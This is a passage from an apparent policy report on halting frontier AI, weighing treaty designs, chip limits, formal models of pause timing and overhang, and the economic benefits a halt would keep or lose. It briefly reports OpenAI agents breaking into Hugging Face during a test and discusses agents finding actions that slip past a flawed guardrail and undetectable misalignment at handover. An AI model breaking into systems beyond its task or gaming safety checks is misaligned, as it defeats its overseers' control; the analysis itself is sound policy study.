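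The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets rules for a long halt and would at first look much like Plan A. After the first year, Plan A's Consortium restarts training and keeps raising its ceiling, while MIRI's coalition keeps the ban until development can proceed safely, which could take decades.

A third version restricts the supply of chips. An employee of Lightcone, an organisation that helped produce the scenario, calls it "Plan A*". Governments would build far fewer data centres and let research on algorithms continue, counting on the shortage of hardware to slow that research. He thinks that in many cases this would gain 15 to 30 years without any other measure. Someone replying in the same thread counted it among about five plans that compete with the published one.

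He gave no calculation, but the formula used earlier for hidden projects gives a rough check. The scenario's last year before superintelligence takes about 100 million chip-years of research using 2029 methods. If methods improved 1.2-fold a year, the shortage would delay superintelligence by 15 years only if the whole world used no more than about 1.3 million H100-equivalents for AI research, and by 30 years only if it used fewer than 80,000. At 1.5-fold a year, even a 15-year delay would require a limit of about 93,000. Chipmakers had sold far more than that by 2025. Governments would therefore have to take existing chips out of research as well as stop the production of new ones, which makes Plan A* look much more like Plan S than its name suggests.

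### Will the parties stay in the deal?

Verification shows a government whether its rival is cheating, but it doesn't give either government a reason to stay in the deal. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* calls the scenario the best blueprint anyone has published but argues that its weakest point is how leaders behave rather than the technology. Even if inspectors produce perfect evidence of a breach, a president may choose not to act on it. A reader who commented on the team's announcement made a related complaint about how the deal begins, objecting that the authors assume the country's leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence with China by 2028, when most politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects.

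Plan A leaves the AI companies in private hands, and the same reader doubts that any government would leave them there once it believed superintelligence was that dangerous. The reader thought the authors had overlooked a simpler idea that would appeal to voters, a government takeover of the companies, though Plan B does merge the main American laboratories into a single project under the president.

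The plan partly answers this, since neither side has to trust the other and a defector loses its data centres. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should first regulate its own companies, which would also slow Chinese developers because they borrow so much from American ones, and then invite China to match it. The team published ideas for domestic rules in August. Starting with domestic rules makes the first step easier, but it doesn't explain what would keep leaders committed in the eighth year. If the plan works, nothing terrible will have happened by then, and the fear that produced the deal will probably have faded.

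### Who decides what is allowed?

"Slow down whenever needed" doesn't specify who decides when slowing down is needed. Inspectors can count chips, but somebody must also decide whether a model has reached the level of top experts, whether a safety case is good enough, and whether the ceiling may rise another step. There is no world regulator, so two national regulators could interpret the same test results differently. One forum critic said this was not much of a plan, because he thought the whole arrangement amounted to watching the laboratories closely and applying pressure when people see something they dislike.

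Kokotajlo pictures the two governments settling such questions through constant cooperation rather than in the text of a treaty. His model is the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when hundreds of officials were in daily contact and planned jointly while spying on each other. That would handle unforeseen disputes far better than a fixed list of rules. But the wartime allies had a common enemy that was visibly trying to kill them, and their cooperation broke down within a few years of its defeat. In Plan A the common enemy is a risk, and American and Chinese experts may disagree in good faith about how large it is.

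Open research helps here more than anywhere else in the plan. If every laboratory publishes its training methods and test results, a Chinese scientist can check an American safety case, a journalist can report any disagreement, and neither government can win an argument just by withholding data. The two governments could still deadlock. In 2031 that would only delay a training run, but in 2040 one government might be convinced that its systems were ready while the other refused to agree.

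### What inspectors can't see

Inspectors also can't check which algorithms researchers have thought of. One forum critic expects researchers to find an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware can run a superintelligence. He wants governments to ban publication of such work, as they have restricted military radar research since the Second World War, and he cites the paper that introduced the transformer, which Google published openly. The authors replied that Plan A tries to slow work on algorithms, and that censorship would make it harder for outsiders to judge risks. Another participant pointed out a flaw in the critic's alternative. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories and kept the results secret, both governments would learn of the dangerous algorithm, and either could run it in secret.

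In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, somebody asked whether the team's model allows for a hidden project that finds a brain-like design. The reply was that such sudden jumps have been rare, and that they would be a bigger worry if there were some reason to expect much more effort to go into looking for them under Plan A. There may be such a reason, because from 2035 customers can hire AI systems as good as the best human researchers, and their conversations are private. Somebody could set a thousand of these systems to work on learning algorithms. To prevent this, the developers would have to train the models to refuse such work almost every time.

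Nobody can inspect whether an AI is aligned, either. The whole deal is meant to allow time to answer that question, and the handover in 2040 depends on getting the answer right. The handover is designed to be irreversible, so a hidden failure at that point could not be undone.

### A growing stock of chips

Tom Davidson's "dry tinder" objection becomes much stronger in the later chapters. Training a model ten times Astra would take most of a day on the chips of 2029, but under four minutes on 60 billion H100-equivalents. No developer could in practice spread one training run over every chip on Earth, but a government that seized even a small part of them could do in weeks what used to take years. Kokotajlo concedes that without a safeguard, if the deal broke down and the race resumed, it would have ten or a hundred times as much computing power as when the deal stopped it.

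Mutually assured compute destruction is meant to return the world to where it was before the deal. That would require destroying 99.7% of the world's 60 billion H100-equivalents, leaving 200 million, as in early 2029. If 1% survived, the race would restart with three times as much compute as before the deal.

By 2035, those chips and the robots they control do most of the world's work and pay for nearly everyone's income. This dependence makes the threat of destroying them a powerful deterrent, but it also gives each government a strong reason to hesitate before carrying out the threat, to tolerate a small breach, or to build enough capacity at home to get through the loss. Building that capacity would defeat the purpose of putting the data centres in Canada and Mongolia.

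*Plan A*, the team's follow-up post, suggests a variant in which governments would limit chips instead of algorithms. They would have far fewer chips to destroy, but there would also be far fewer AI workers in the 2030s, and therefore much less of the growth that is supposed to pay for the dividend and make the deal worth keeping.

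## Do formal models say that a pause lowers the risk?

A pause lowers the risk in some formal models but not in others, depending mainly on what people achieve during the pause and on whether faster progress is more dangerous. *AI 2040* gives a probability for each path, but these are judgements, and a reader who doubts one can't trace it back to an assumption. A few economists and philosophers have written equations for how the risk builds up over time. The inputs are often the same sort of judgements, but the equations show which ones determine the result.

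### Standing still and moving up

These models usually represent the risk of catastrophe as a hazard, meaning the chance per month that it happens if it hasn't already. Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12, or a probability of about 11%.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of hazard in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard comes from having a system of a given capability in the world, so it builds up with every month that passes. Step hazard comes from building a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, so it builds up with every gain in capability. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, combines the two:

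hazard per month = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, h(F) is the state hazard at that level, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Speed is how fast capability rises. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves both hazards.

If S stays at zero, a developer who moves slowly spends more months at each level and so accumulates more state hazard. The total step hazard stays the same, because the developer still takes every step. Slowing down can therefore lower the risk only if people learn something in the extra time, or if the delay shortens the time spent at the most dangerous levels.

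### A pause in which nobody learns anything

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between AI that fully automates programming (F = 0) and AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental tasks (F = 1). He assumes, following the AI Futures Project, that at full speed this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of losing control of AI. This is pessimistic, since the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5–10%. In his model, computing power doubles every six months, and research speeds up with the square root of the computing power devoted to it and as AI models improve. Developers therefore cover the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, and Gan assigns three quarters of the risk to that half.

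Suppose developers pause for 12 months at the start and safety research makes no progress. The state hazard at the starting level is 0.00235 a month, so the pause adds 12 × 0.00235 = 0.0282 to the cumulative hazard. Computing power quadruples during the pause, and development resumes at twice its original speed. The climb to F = 1 then takes about 11 months instead of 18, which reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.201 because people spend less time living with the most dangerous models. Overall, the cumulative hazard falls by 0.173, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.72 percentage points, from 75% to about 70%.

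A later pause freezes a more dangerous model, so the time spent paused adds more risk. A pause that begins at month 12.8 adds as much risk as it removes, and any later pause raises the overall risk. One that begins at month 15 raises it by 7.7 points. A lower starting risk would not change the break-even month, because it would shrink the added and removed risk in the same proportion.

A pause surprisingly helps even when nobody learns anything during it, but this result depends on several assumptions. State hazard has to rise steeply with capability. If the hazard were the same at every level, any pause without learning would do harm. Computing power also has to keep growing during the pause. If it stood still, developers would resume at the old speed, and the pause would only add 0.0282 to the risk.

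Finally, step hazard has to be proportional to speed. Doubling the speed then doubles the step hazard per month but halves the number of months, so the total doesn't change. Gan warns that a fast catch-up could add risk if step hazard rose more than proportionally. He gives no figure for this, but his equations can supply one. If step hazard grew with the square of speed, the faster climb would add about 0.287, which is more than the 0.201 it saves. The table shows how a 12-month pause at the start would change the 75% risk:

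| During the pause | Step hazard proportional to speed | Step hazard grows with the square of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power keeps growing | 4.7 points lower | 2.7 points higher |
| Computing power stands still | 0.7 points higher | 0.7 points higher |

Nobody has measured how step hazard depends on speed. If each new model is a separate gamble, it may not matter much whether the gambles come a month or a year apart. But if people find faults by using one model before they build the next, they miss more faults when the interval is halved, and the square is closer to the truth. The second view seems more plausible for AI, because researchers have often discovered a model's faults only after its release.

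### What safety research changes

In Gan's main scenario, each month of safety research, using the usual 5% of computing power, removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan chose that figure so that a 12-month pause with no growth in computing power would cut the risk from 75% to the 40% that the AI Futures Project had estimated for a regime of strict safety checks. Because the 40% is an input, the model doesn't confirm that estimate.

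Given that input, a well-run pause greatly lowers the risk. If developers pause for a year at the start, move all their capability research into safety, and then resume at the original pace, the risk falls to 15%. If they instead pause for a year from month 10 and use all the chips to serve customers, it falls only to about 63%.

A short pause is worth taking as long as

(knowledge gained per month) × (hazard still ahead) > (hazard of standing still)

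At the start, the left side is about 0.119 and the right side 0.002. By month 15.9 they are equal, because the current model has become dangerous and little of the rise in capability remains to be made safer. The case for waiting is stronger if more capable models are better subjects for safety research. If they make the research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learn early no longer applies at the end, the best time to start a year's pause is month 9.2. Waiting until then lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%.

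The AI Futures Project has also proposed a risk ceiling, for example a 1% chance of catastrophe per company per month. Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both such a ceiling and that no stage of development would arrive more than 12 months late, since a rival might catch up in that time. He sets the ceiling for three companies together at 0.0492 a month. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be about 57 times this ceiling, so researchers would have to halve the hazard almost six times. That would take at least 17 months, even with every chip devoted to safety research.

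The deadline allows 30. The regulator cannot keep both promises under any plan if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes. If it is at least 0.69 times as productive, the regulator can keep both with a year of pure safety research followed by the original development path. Between those two values, it is not known whether any plan would work. The regulator has to make the promises before anyone knows how productive the research is.

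A ceiling can raise the total risk if safety research is only a quarter as productive as assumed. Developers then have to move so slowly to stay under the ceiling that the hazard, although lower each month, adds up over several more years. In one version of the calculation, the risk rises from 75% to 95%.

Gan's scenario always ends with AI that beats top experts, but his equations can also describe a permanent halt at the starting level. If safety doesn't improve, the starting hazard of 0.00235 a month amounts to about 2.8% a year, or a 50% chance of catastrophe within 25 years. If safety research continues at the usual rate, the hazard shrinks so quickly that the total risk over all future time is under 3%. In this model, the risk under a permanent halt therefore depends heavily on whether people can make the permitted models safer. The 0.00235 comes from a hazard curve that Gan assumed,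 so neither the 50% nor the 3% is a forecast.

### Overhang

Overhang is unused computing power, or unused methods, that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump when the pause ends. Gan's scenario already has some overhang after a one-year pause, and a longer pause would create far more. If computing power kept doubling every six months during a five-year pause, it would grow a thousandfold. By the same equations, research would restart 32 times as fast, and developers would cover the 18-month climb in about a month.

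Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists overhang among the ways a pause could backfire. He adds that people would miss the chance to learn from living with weaker AI. The fast catch-up is a benefit in Gan's equations only because of how they treat speed. A climb through every level up to top experts seems unlikely to be as safe per step if it takes a month as it would be over a year and a half.

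AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for lessons about AI, looked at whether other technologies had shown an overhang and concluded that they had not. That counts against the idea that overhang is a general law. But a commenter objected that most technologies are limited by how fast research on the technology itself advances. Computers improved enormously after the last Apollo mission in 1972, for example, but that didn't make a return to the Moon sudden or easy. The commenter said AI may instead be limited by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not anybody pauses.

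A closer parallel from AI's own history is AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. Its methods came mostly from the 1980s and 1990s, and its developers trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. The hardware had improved for years for reasons unrelated to AI, and AI advanced suddenly when researchers began to use it properly.

The size of the overhang also depends on how many chips people keep buying during a pause. AI companies' orders pay for much of the research and factory building behind new chips, so a ban on large training runs might slow chip progress. But people would still want chips to run existing models, and that demand could be large enough to keep chip factories expanding.

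A halt on chips as well as training would stop hardware from piling up, and the hardwired pause is meant to do this while letting inference keep growing. Better methods could still accumulate unless governments also restricted research.

Another answer is to limit how fast development restarts. After a 12-month pause in Gan's scenario, a company needs only 12.5% of its chips, instead of 50%, to follow the original development path at the original speed. It can use the rest for safety research, so the overhang can benefit safety. But somebody has to enforce the 12.5% limit after the pause ends, when the company's competitors can also resume development.

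### Lives lost while waiting

None of this accounts for the harm that delay could do. About 62 million people die each year, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence might save most of them by curing disease and ageing. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who are already alive.

Suppose that the average person has 40 years left, and that successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a risk x of killing everybody at once, then launching now gives people a longer expected life than never launching whenever

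(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. Such a high figure mostly reflects the choice between now and never. In his next model people can wait, and safety research lowers the initial risk p at a steady rate r per year. The best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here m₀ is today's death rate of 1/40 a year and m₁ is 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is below 1, people should launch at once. The formula gives these delays, in years:

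| Initial risk | 2% of the risk removed each year | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 20 | 14 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

A long delay makes sense only when the risk starts high and falls slowly. If the risk falls fast, a short delay gives people most of the benefit of waiting, but if it hardly falls, most people die before they benefit from the delay. With Gan's inputs, an initial risk of 75% and research that removes about 64% of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a delay of between three and four years.

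The delays are short partly because people in this model accept a high risk at launch. Whenever waiting is worthwhile, they wait until the risk has fallen to a level that doesn't depend on the starting risk. With 10% progress a year, they launch at a 19% chance of human extinction. The delays also depend heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the 9.4-year delay in the table would become about 20 years.

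Bostrom also finds that the best delay is longer if people care less about the distant future or value each extra year of life less than the one before. A better quality of life after superintelligence shortens it. Giving extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor usually shortens it too, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. If effective anti-ageing medicine arrived without superintelligence, the best delay could be much longer, perhaps 50 years.

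He expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists but before anyone deploys it, because researchers can then test the system itself. He therefore thinks the best plan is often to build such a system quickly and then pause for a few months or years. Gan's scenario favours an early pause because its hazard comes from any capable model in the world, tested or not, and rises steeply toward the end. The two recommendations differ mostly over whether people can safely keep a finished, very powerful system in a laboratory while they study it.

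In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerationism, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The label is a little unfair, because Bostrom recommends a pause late in development, though he does want people to reach that point quickly. The more serious objection is that his calculation ignores everyone not yet born. If future generations count, extinction is vastly worse than a few decades of ordinary deaths, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays could then be worthwhile. In a note on the forum version of his paper, he explains that he had planned to analyse timing from that perspective too but set it aside. The paper therefore shows that delay harms people alive now, but leaves open whether that harm should decide when to build superintelligence.

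### Growth and the risk of extinction

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) study how fast technology as a whole should advance if some existing technology could already destroy civilisation. Their main variables are the growth rate of technology, the yearly risk at each level of technology, and how much consumption society gives up for safety. They find that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

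The result depends on the assumption that stagnation is risky. If a civilisation stays at a level with a 0.1% yearly risk of destruction, it has a 63% chance of being destroyed within a thousand years. If it instead goes through a century of 0.2% yearly risk and then becomes safe, the chance is 18%. In an earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that faster growth shortens the time spent at each dangerous level. It also makes people richer sooner, and richer people will give up more consumption for safety, so risk may first rise and then fall.

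A newsletter article, *AI acceleration*, presented that earlier version under the heading "Why faster may be safer". But the 2024 paper describes speeding up all technologies equally, including the ones that protect people. Vaccines, safety research and most other technology could still advance during a halt on frontier AI, so the result doesn't show that such a halt would raise the risk. Given the result, though, supporters of a very long halt have to explain which dangers will remain during it and what will reduce them.

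Stanford economist Charles Jones considered AI directly in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that boosts growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

In a simple version of the model, how long to run the AI depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption. If doubling people's income halves the value of an extra dollar to them, the planner should run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If doubling their income cuts that value to a quarter, the planner should stop after about four and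 a half years, at a risk of about 4%. The planner stops sooner in the second case because people gain less from further consumption as they get richer, so they have less reason to risk their lives for it.

Jones also finds that the planner should tolerate much more risk if AI lowers death rates. In his model, extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and the planner is weighing lives that AI might end against lives it might extend. So the case for running the risk depends more on whether AI would help people live longer than on whether it would make them richer.

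### Cheating, politics and enforcement

In all these calculations, one decision-maker chooses the pace. Gan assumes that companies follow the rules, and he represents the rival only by a fixed 12-month deadline. A small change to Bostrom's formula shows how cheating could shorten the best delay. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay was 9.4 years. If a hidden project also has a 5% chance each year of launching its own system, still at the original 50% risk, the best delay falls to 5.7 years. If that yearly chance is 10%, the best delay falls to about four years.

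Enforcement also costs money. *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan's companion paper, gives an example in which two rival countries have reason to keep a pause for only about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

Politics could upset the best schedule. Bostrom worries that a pause might come too early and discredit later ones, or that an exemption for national security might move the work into military laboratories. A short moratorium might also become permanent because each new group of leaders has its own reasons to wait, and the institutions enforcing it might outlast its purpose. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes. He thinks the least risky option is for the leading developer to pause only while it is ahead, since this needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he says current leads last only a few months, which is shorter than most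 of the optimal delays given by his formula.

Gan's ceiling also requires assessors who can measure the risk of losing control of an AI. The ceiling works out at about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and nobody has a method that could tell a 1.6% monthly risk from a 5% one. A company that disliked its assessor's estimate could hire an expert to defend a lower one, and the regulator would have no measurement to settle the dispute.

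## Which benefits would be kept, and which lost or delayed?

Nearly every proposal for a halt would let people keep using today's models and spreading them through the economy. Most specialised systems for medicine, materials and weather would also be allowed, but the largest would need written exceptions. Discoveries that depend on more capable general models would come later or not at all.

### Could today's models drive years of growth?

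Semafor argued in a column on Plan A that if frontier development stopped immediately, current capabilities could still drive years of innovation and growth, given enough data centres. Rodriguez believes much the same, but neither offers a calculation.

Studies of particular jobs have found productivity gains. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, found that customer-support staff resolved about 15% more problems per hour with an AI assistant built on a model far weaker than today's. But a gain on one task doesn't raise a company's output by the same amount. If AI writes a program faster, somebody still has to decide what to build, test the program and find users for it.

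A simple calculation suggests what this could add up to. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect within ten years by the average cost saving on those tasks. The first row below uses his inputs, and the other two vary them.

| Tasks affected | Cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years | Per year |
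|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 20% | 14% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 40% | 29% | 12% | 1.1% |

Acemoglu based his estimate of the savings on experiments with early chatbots. Current models can do much more, so the bottom row isn't unreasonable, but nobody has measured the savings across the economy. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* reported in July 2026 that there was no established method for measuring AI's productivity gains, and that no study had found a significant effect on the labour market as a whole.

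Electricity is the usual precedent for a long delay. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and about half in 1920. Owners had to redesign their factories before they gained much. The comparison supports Semafor's claim about timing, though motors kept improving during those decades, and AI models would improve much less under a halt. The claim is therefore plausible for up to about one percentage point of extra growth a year, but unsupported for the boom that AI companies predict.

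### Keeping old models useful

A model whose knowledge ends in 2026 would be a poor medical assistant in 2032. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows for updates by setting a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on each post-training run, a category that includes all further training of models made before the agreement. Since training takes six operations per weight per token, a developer could train a model of 10¹¹ weights on about 170 billion new tokens in one run. Medical journals publish roughly 1.5 million papers a year, or 15 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens each. Training the same model on a year's papers would stay below the 10²² FLOP at which a run needs approval.

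Larger updates would need written consent from both an American and a Chinese inspector. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, so an urgent safety repair that needed a new method would have to wait until officials had added it.

The price of AI output would probably fall more slowly. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the price of computing power falls by 30% a year and the price of a token of AI output by 98%. Much of the difference presumably comes from newer, smaller models that match older, larger ones. If the only savings came from computing power, and its price kept falling by 30% a year, a 98% cut in token prices would take eleven years instead of one. Developers could still distil existing models into smaller ones under MIRI's limits, so the slowdown might be less severe.

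After 2030, Plan A would also ban the training of new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Alexander calls this a genuine loss of freedom, although he doubts that companies would still give away models that cost $10 billion to train.

It is harder to tell which benefits the Sanders-Casar bill would keep. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The sponsors do say in their press release, reprinted by Orlando Advocate, that existing models can hack computers and automate research to build smarter AI. The bill would have officials supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as unauthorised cyberattacks. But a model that can find a security flaw in a bank's software can also help the bank fix it, and nobody knows how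 to remove the first skill without damaging the second. Programmers might keep their AI assistants but find them less useful.

### Models built for one science

Most specialised scientific models need little computation compared with chat models. The figures below are rough, and several assume the usual 40% utilisation.

| Model | Purpose | Training FLOP | A new model of this size under MIRI's draft |
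|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Shapes of proteins | 3 × 10²¹ | No approval needed |
| GraphCast | Ten-day weather forecasts | 9 × 10²¹ | No approval needed |
| AlphaFold 3 | How proteins bind to DNA and drugs | 5 × 10²² | Approval needed |
| ESM3 | Design of new proteins | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Exception needed |
| Evo 2 | Reading and writing DNA | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Exception needed |

A halt would hardly affect AI for weather forecasting or materials science, unless officials counted its methods as forbidden research. These models need little computing power. Google DeepMind trained its weather model, GraphCast, on 32 chips for about four weeks. GraphCast produces a forecast in under a minute and beat the leading conventional system on about 90% of the measures its developers tested. Materials science needs even less computing power; Microsoft's MatterGen, which proposes new crystals, has only about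 47 million weights.

Biology is the exception because its models learn from trillions of letters of DNA and protein sequence. All five models in the table would fit under the 10²⁵ FLOP limit in the Sanders-Casar bill, but a successor to Evo 2 trained with ten times the computation would not.

MIRI's draft would preserve some benefits through exceptions. Its technical body could authorise training runs even above 10²⁴ FLOP for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and other activities that its director-general considers safe. It could also presume approval for smaller runs. The United States and China could each veto an exception, and either might be tempted to do so if the other's drug companies stood to gain most.

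Evo 2 shows why such exceptions are hard to write. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit laboratory in California, and its partners built it with a design that processes very long sequences using less computation than a transformer. The same design might also help someone train a language model. An exception for biology could therefore let forbidden research continue as biology research, but refusing the exception could block a better tool for studying genetic disease.

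The same tools can also be dangerous. In 2025, researchers at Arc and Stanford used Evo 2 and its predecessor to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. Doctors hope to use such viruses to treat infections that resist antibiotics. Sanders and Casar's press release lists AI's ability to create "never-before-seen viruses" among the dangers that justify their bill.

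### General knowledge without an agent

Narrow models do best where scientists have collected a lot of data in one format. AlphaFold 2 learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had spent decades working out. No comparable archive exists for most questions in medicine, so researchers have looked for ways to build AI systems with broad knowledge but no goals of their own.

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) using many separate AI services, each with a bounded task, a time limit and a budget. To design a bridge, one service might propose plans, another might look for weaknesses, and a third might estimate costs, while people chose among the results. Together the services could do anything a superintelligent agent could, but none would pursue a long-term aim.

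The writer Gwern Branwen had already made the main objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that a system that chooses its own actions, data and experiments learns faster and earns more than one that waits for instructions, so customers will prefer the agent. Events have mostly supported him. Developers got translation, programming and legal knowledge from a single general model, rather than the separate services Drexler had expected, and then turned that model into an agent. However, companies do mostly give their agents tasks that end. That isn't enough to make the agents safe, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on a bounded test.

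Drexler's services would also automate AI research, which he thought could happen without creating a self-improving agent. A halt would forbid automating AI research, so only part of his design could be used under a halt.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence*, proposed a stricter version with colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. It weighs them all instead of picking a favourite:

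P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose one theory has a 90% probability of being true and implies that an experiment is harmless, while another has a 10% probability and implies a 50% chance of disaster. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would approve the experiment. Scientist AI would report a 5% chance of disaster by weighing both theories. Bengio and his colleagues want to use Scientist AI for research and as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action when the estimated risk is too high.

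The mathematics is sound, but no computer can list every theory about medicine or human behaviour, so a neural network would have to approximate the sum over them. When Bengio's group published the proposal, it had tested related methods on small problems, not on a system that could replace a frontier model. If the approximation were wrong somewhere, an agent searching for an action that passed the guardrail might find one that passed only because of the error. Customers could also turn the system into an agent as easily as any other passive model.

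How a halt would affect Scientist AI depends on what the halt restricted. Aguirre's liability rules would favour it because it is passive. Under MIRI's draft, it would need an exception if training it took more than 10²⁴ FLOP. An exception for a general model is much harder to justify than one for a protein model.

### Discoveries credited to frontier models

The clearest successes of general models in 2026 were in mathematics. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) cite OpenAI's September announcement of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as evidence that the predicted explosion in capabilities is already happening. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by the same unreleased model.

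Many of these come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anyone can rerun that check, although a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. At 40 hours per manuscript, refereeing all 722 would take one person about 16 years, so independent confirmation will lag far behind the announcements.

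In biology, it can be unclear how much credit the model deserves. Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. The discovery may be real and useful either way, but it is weak evidence that Claude could have made it without the group.

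These results also came from models that already exist. A halt that permitted all existing models would let mathematicians keep using the released ones, and use OpenAI's unreleased one if the company were allowed to offer it. They would lose only what later models could add, which is much harder to estimate.

The delay would probably affect medicine less than mathematics at first. A new drug commonly takes ten years or more to reach patients, and around nine in ten candidates that enter human trials fail. A much better model might choose better candidates, but measuring five-year survival would still take five years unless the model also found an earlier sign of survival that regulators trusted. If Amodei is right that much stronger models could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, a long halt would lead to many preventable deaths. Results from existing models, including their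 successes in mathematics, don't yet show whether he is right.

### What investors would lose

Much of the investment in AI is a bet on models that don't exist yet. NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend more than $1 trillion on capital investment in 2027. They have also committed almost $2.4 trillion to leases, energy and similar items, most of them related to AI. Bloomberg Economics estimates that AI investment accounted for about half of America's roughly 2% economic growth over the past year.

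The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has gained nearly $33 trillion in value since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and twenty companies account for almost three quarters of that gain. AI optimism was the main reason for the past year's gains, according to Digital Journal's *Slow the AI race?* (2026). Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned that the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 could fall by as much as half if spending on AI didn't pay off.

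A halt wouldn't destroy all of this value, because customers would still pay to use existing models and the chips that run them would still earn money. But it would remove most of the demand for chips used to develop new models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training. Developers would save that kind of spending, so one with popular models might become more profitable for a few years while its chip suppliers lost sales.

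The damage would reach well beyond the United States. The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026) reports that South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand benefit especially from supplying hardware, and that AI investment is offsetting much of the harm from the war in the Middle East.

Chip owners have the best claim to compensation. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets the government take private property for public use if it pays the owner, and Scher and colleagues suggest that this could be the legal basis for moving American chips into monitored buildings. Owners of large data centres would keep their property and could still use it for permitted work. If a government destroyed chips, as the plan for inference-only chips requires, the bill would be much larger. The 20 million H100-equivalents estimated for the start of 2027 would cost about $600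 billion at $30,000 each, though owners could claim less for used chips.

Shareholders would have a weaker claim to compensation for the profits they had expected from superintelligence. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court upheld a state ban on making alcohol and held that the state owed nothing to a brewer whose buildings were worth far less as a result. Later courts have required compensation in some cases where a regulation went too far, so AI companies would sue. Unless Congress helped them, ordinary savers whose pensions hold technology shares would probably bear much of the loss.

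### Has anyone priced a halt?

No published economic model appears to have estimated which benefits would be kept, lost or delayed if superintelligence were prevented. The nearest official estimate, in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), is for a different shock, in which disappointment over productivity or profits causes a sharp fall in AI investment and share prices. This would reduce world output by 1.1% and American output by 1.8% by 2028, according to *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026). An IMF official thought a global recession was unlikely even in that scenario.

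For the United States, 1.8% is somewhat more than $500 billion a year. A halt could be worse for investors than the IMF's scenario, because it would be imposed by law and might take effect overnight. It could also be milder for everyone else, because today's models would remain as useful as before, whereas in the IMF's scenario AI turns out to be less useful than people hoped.

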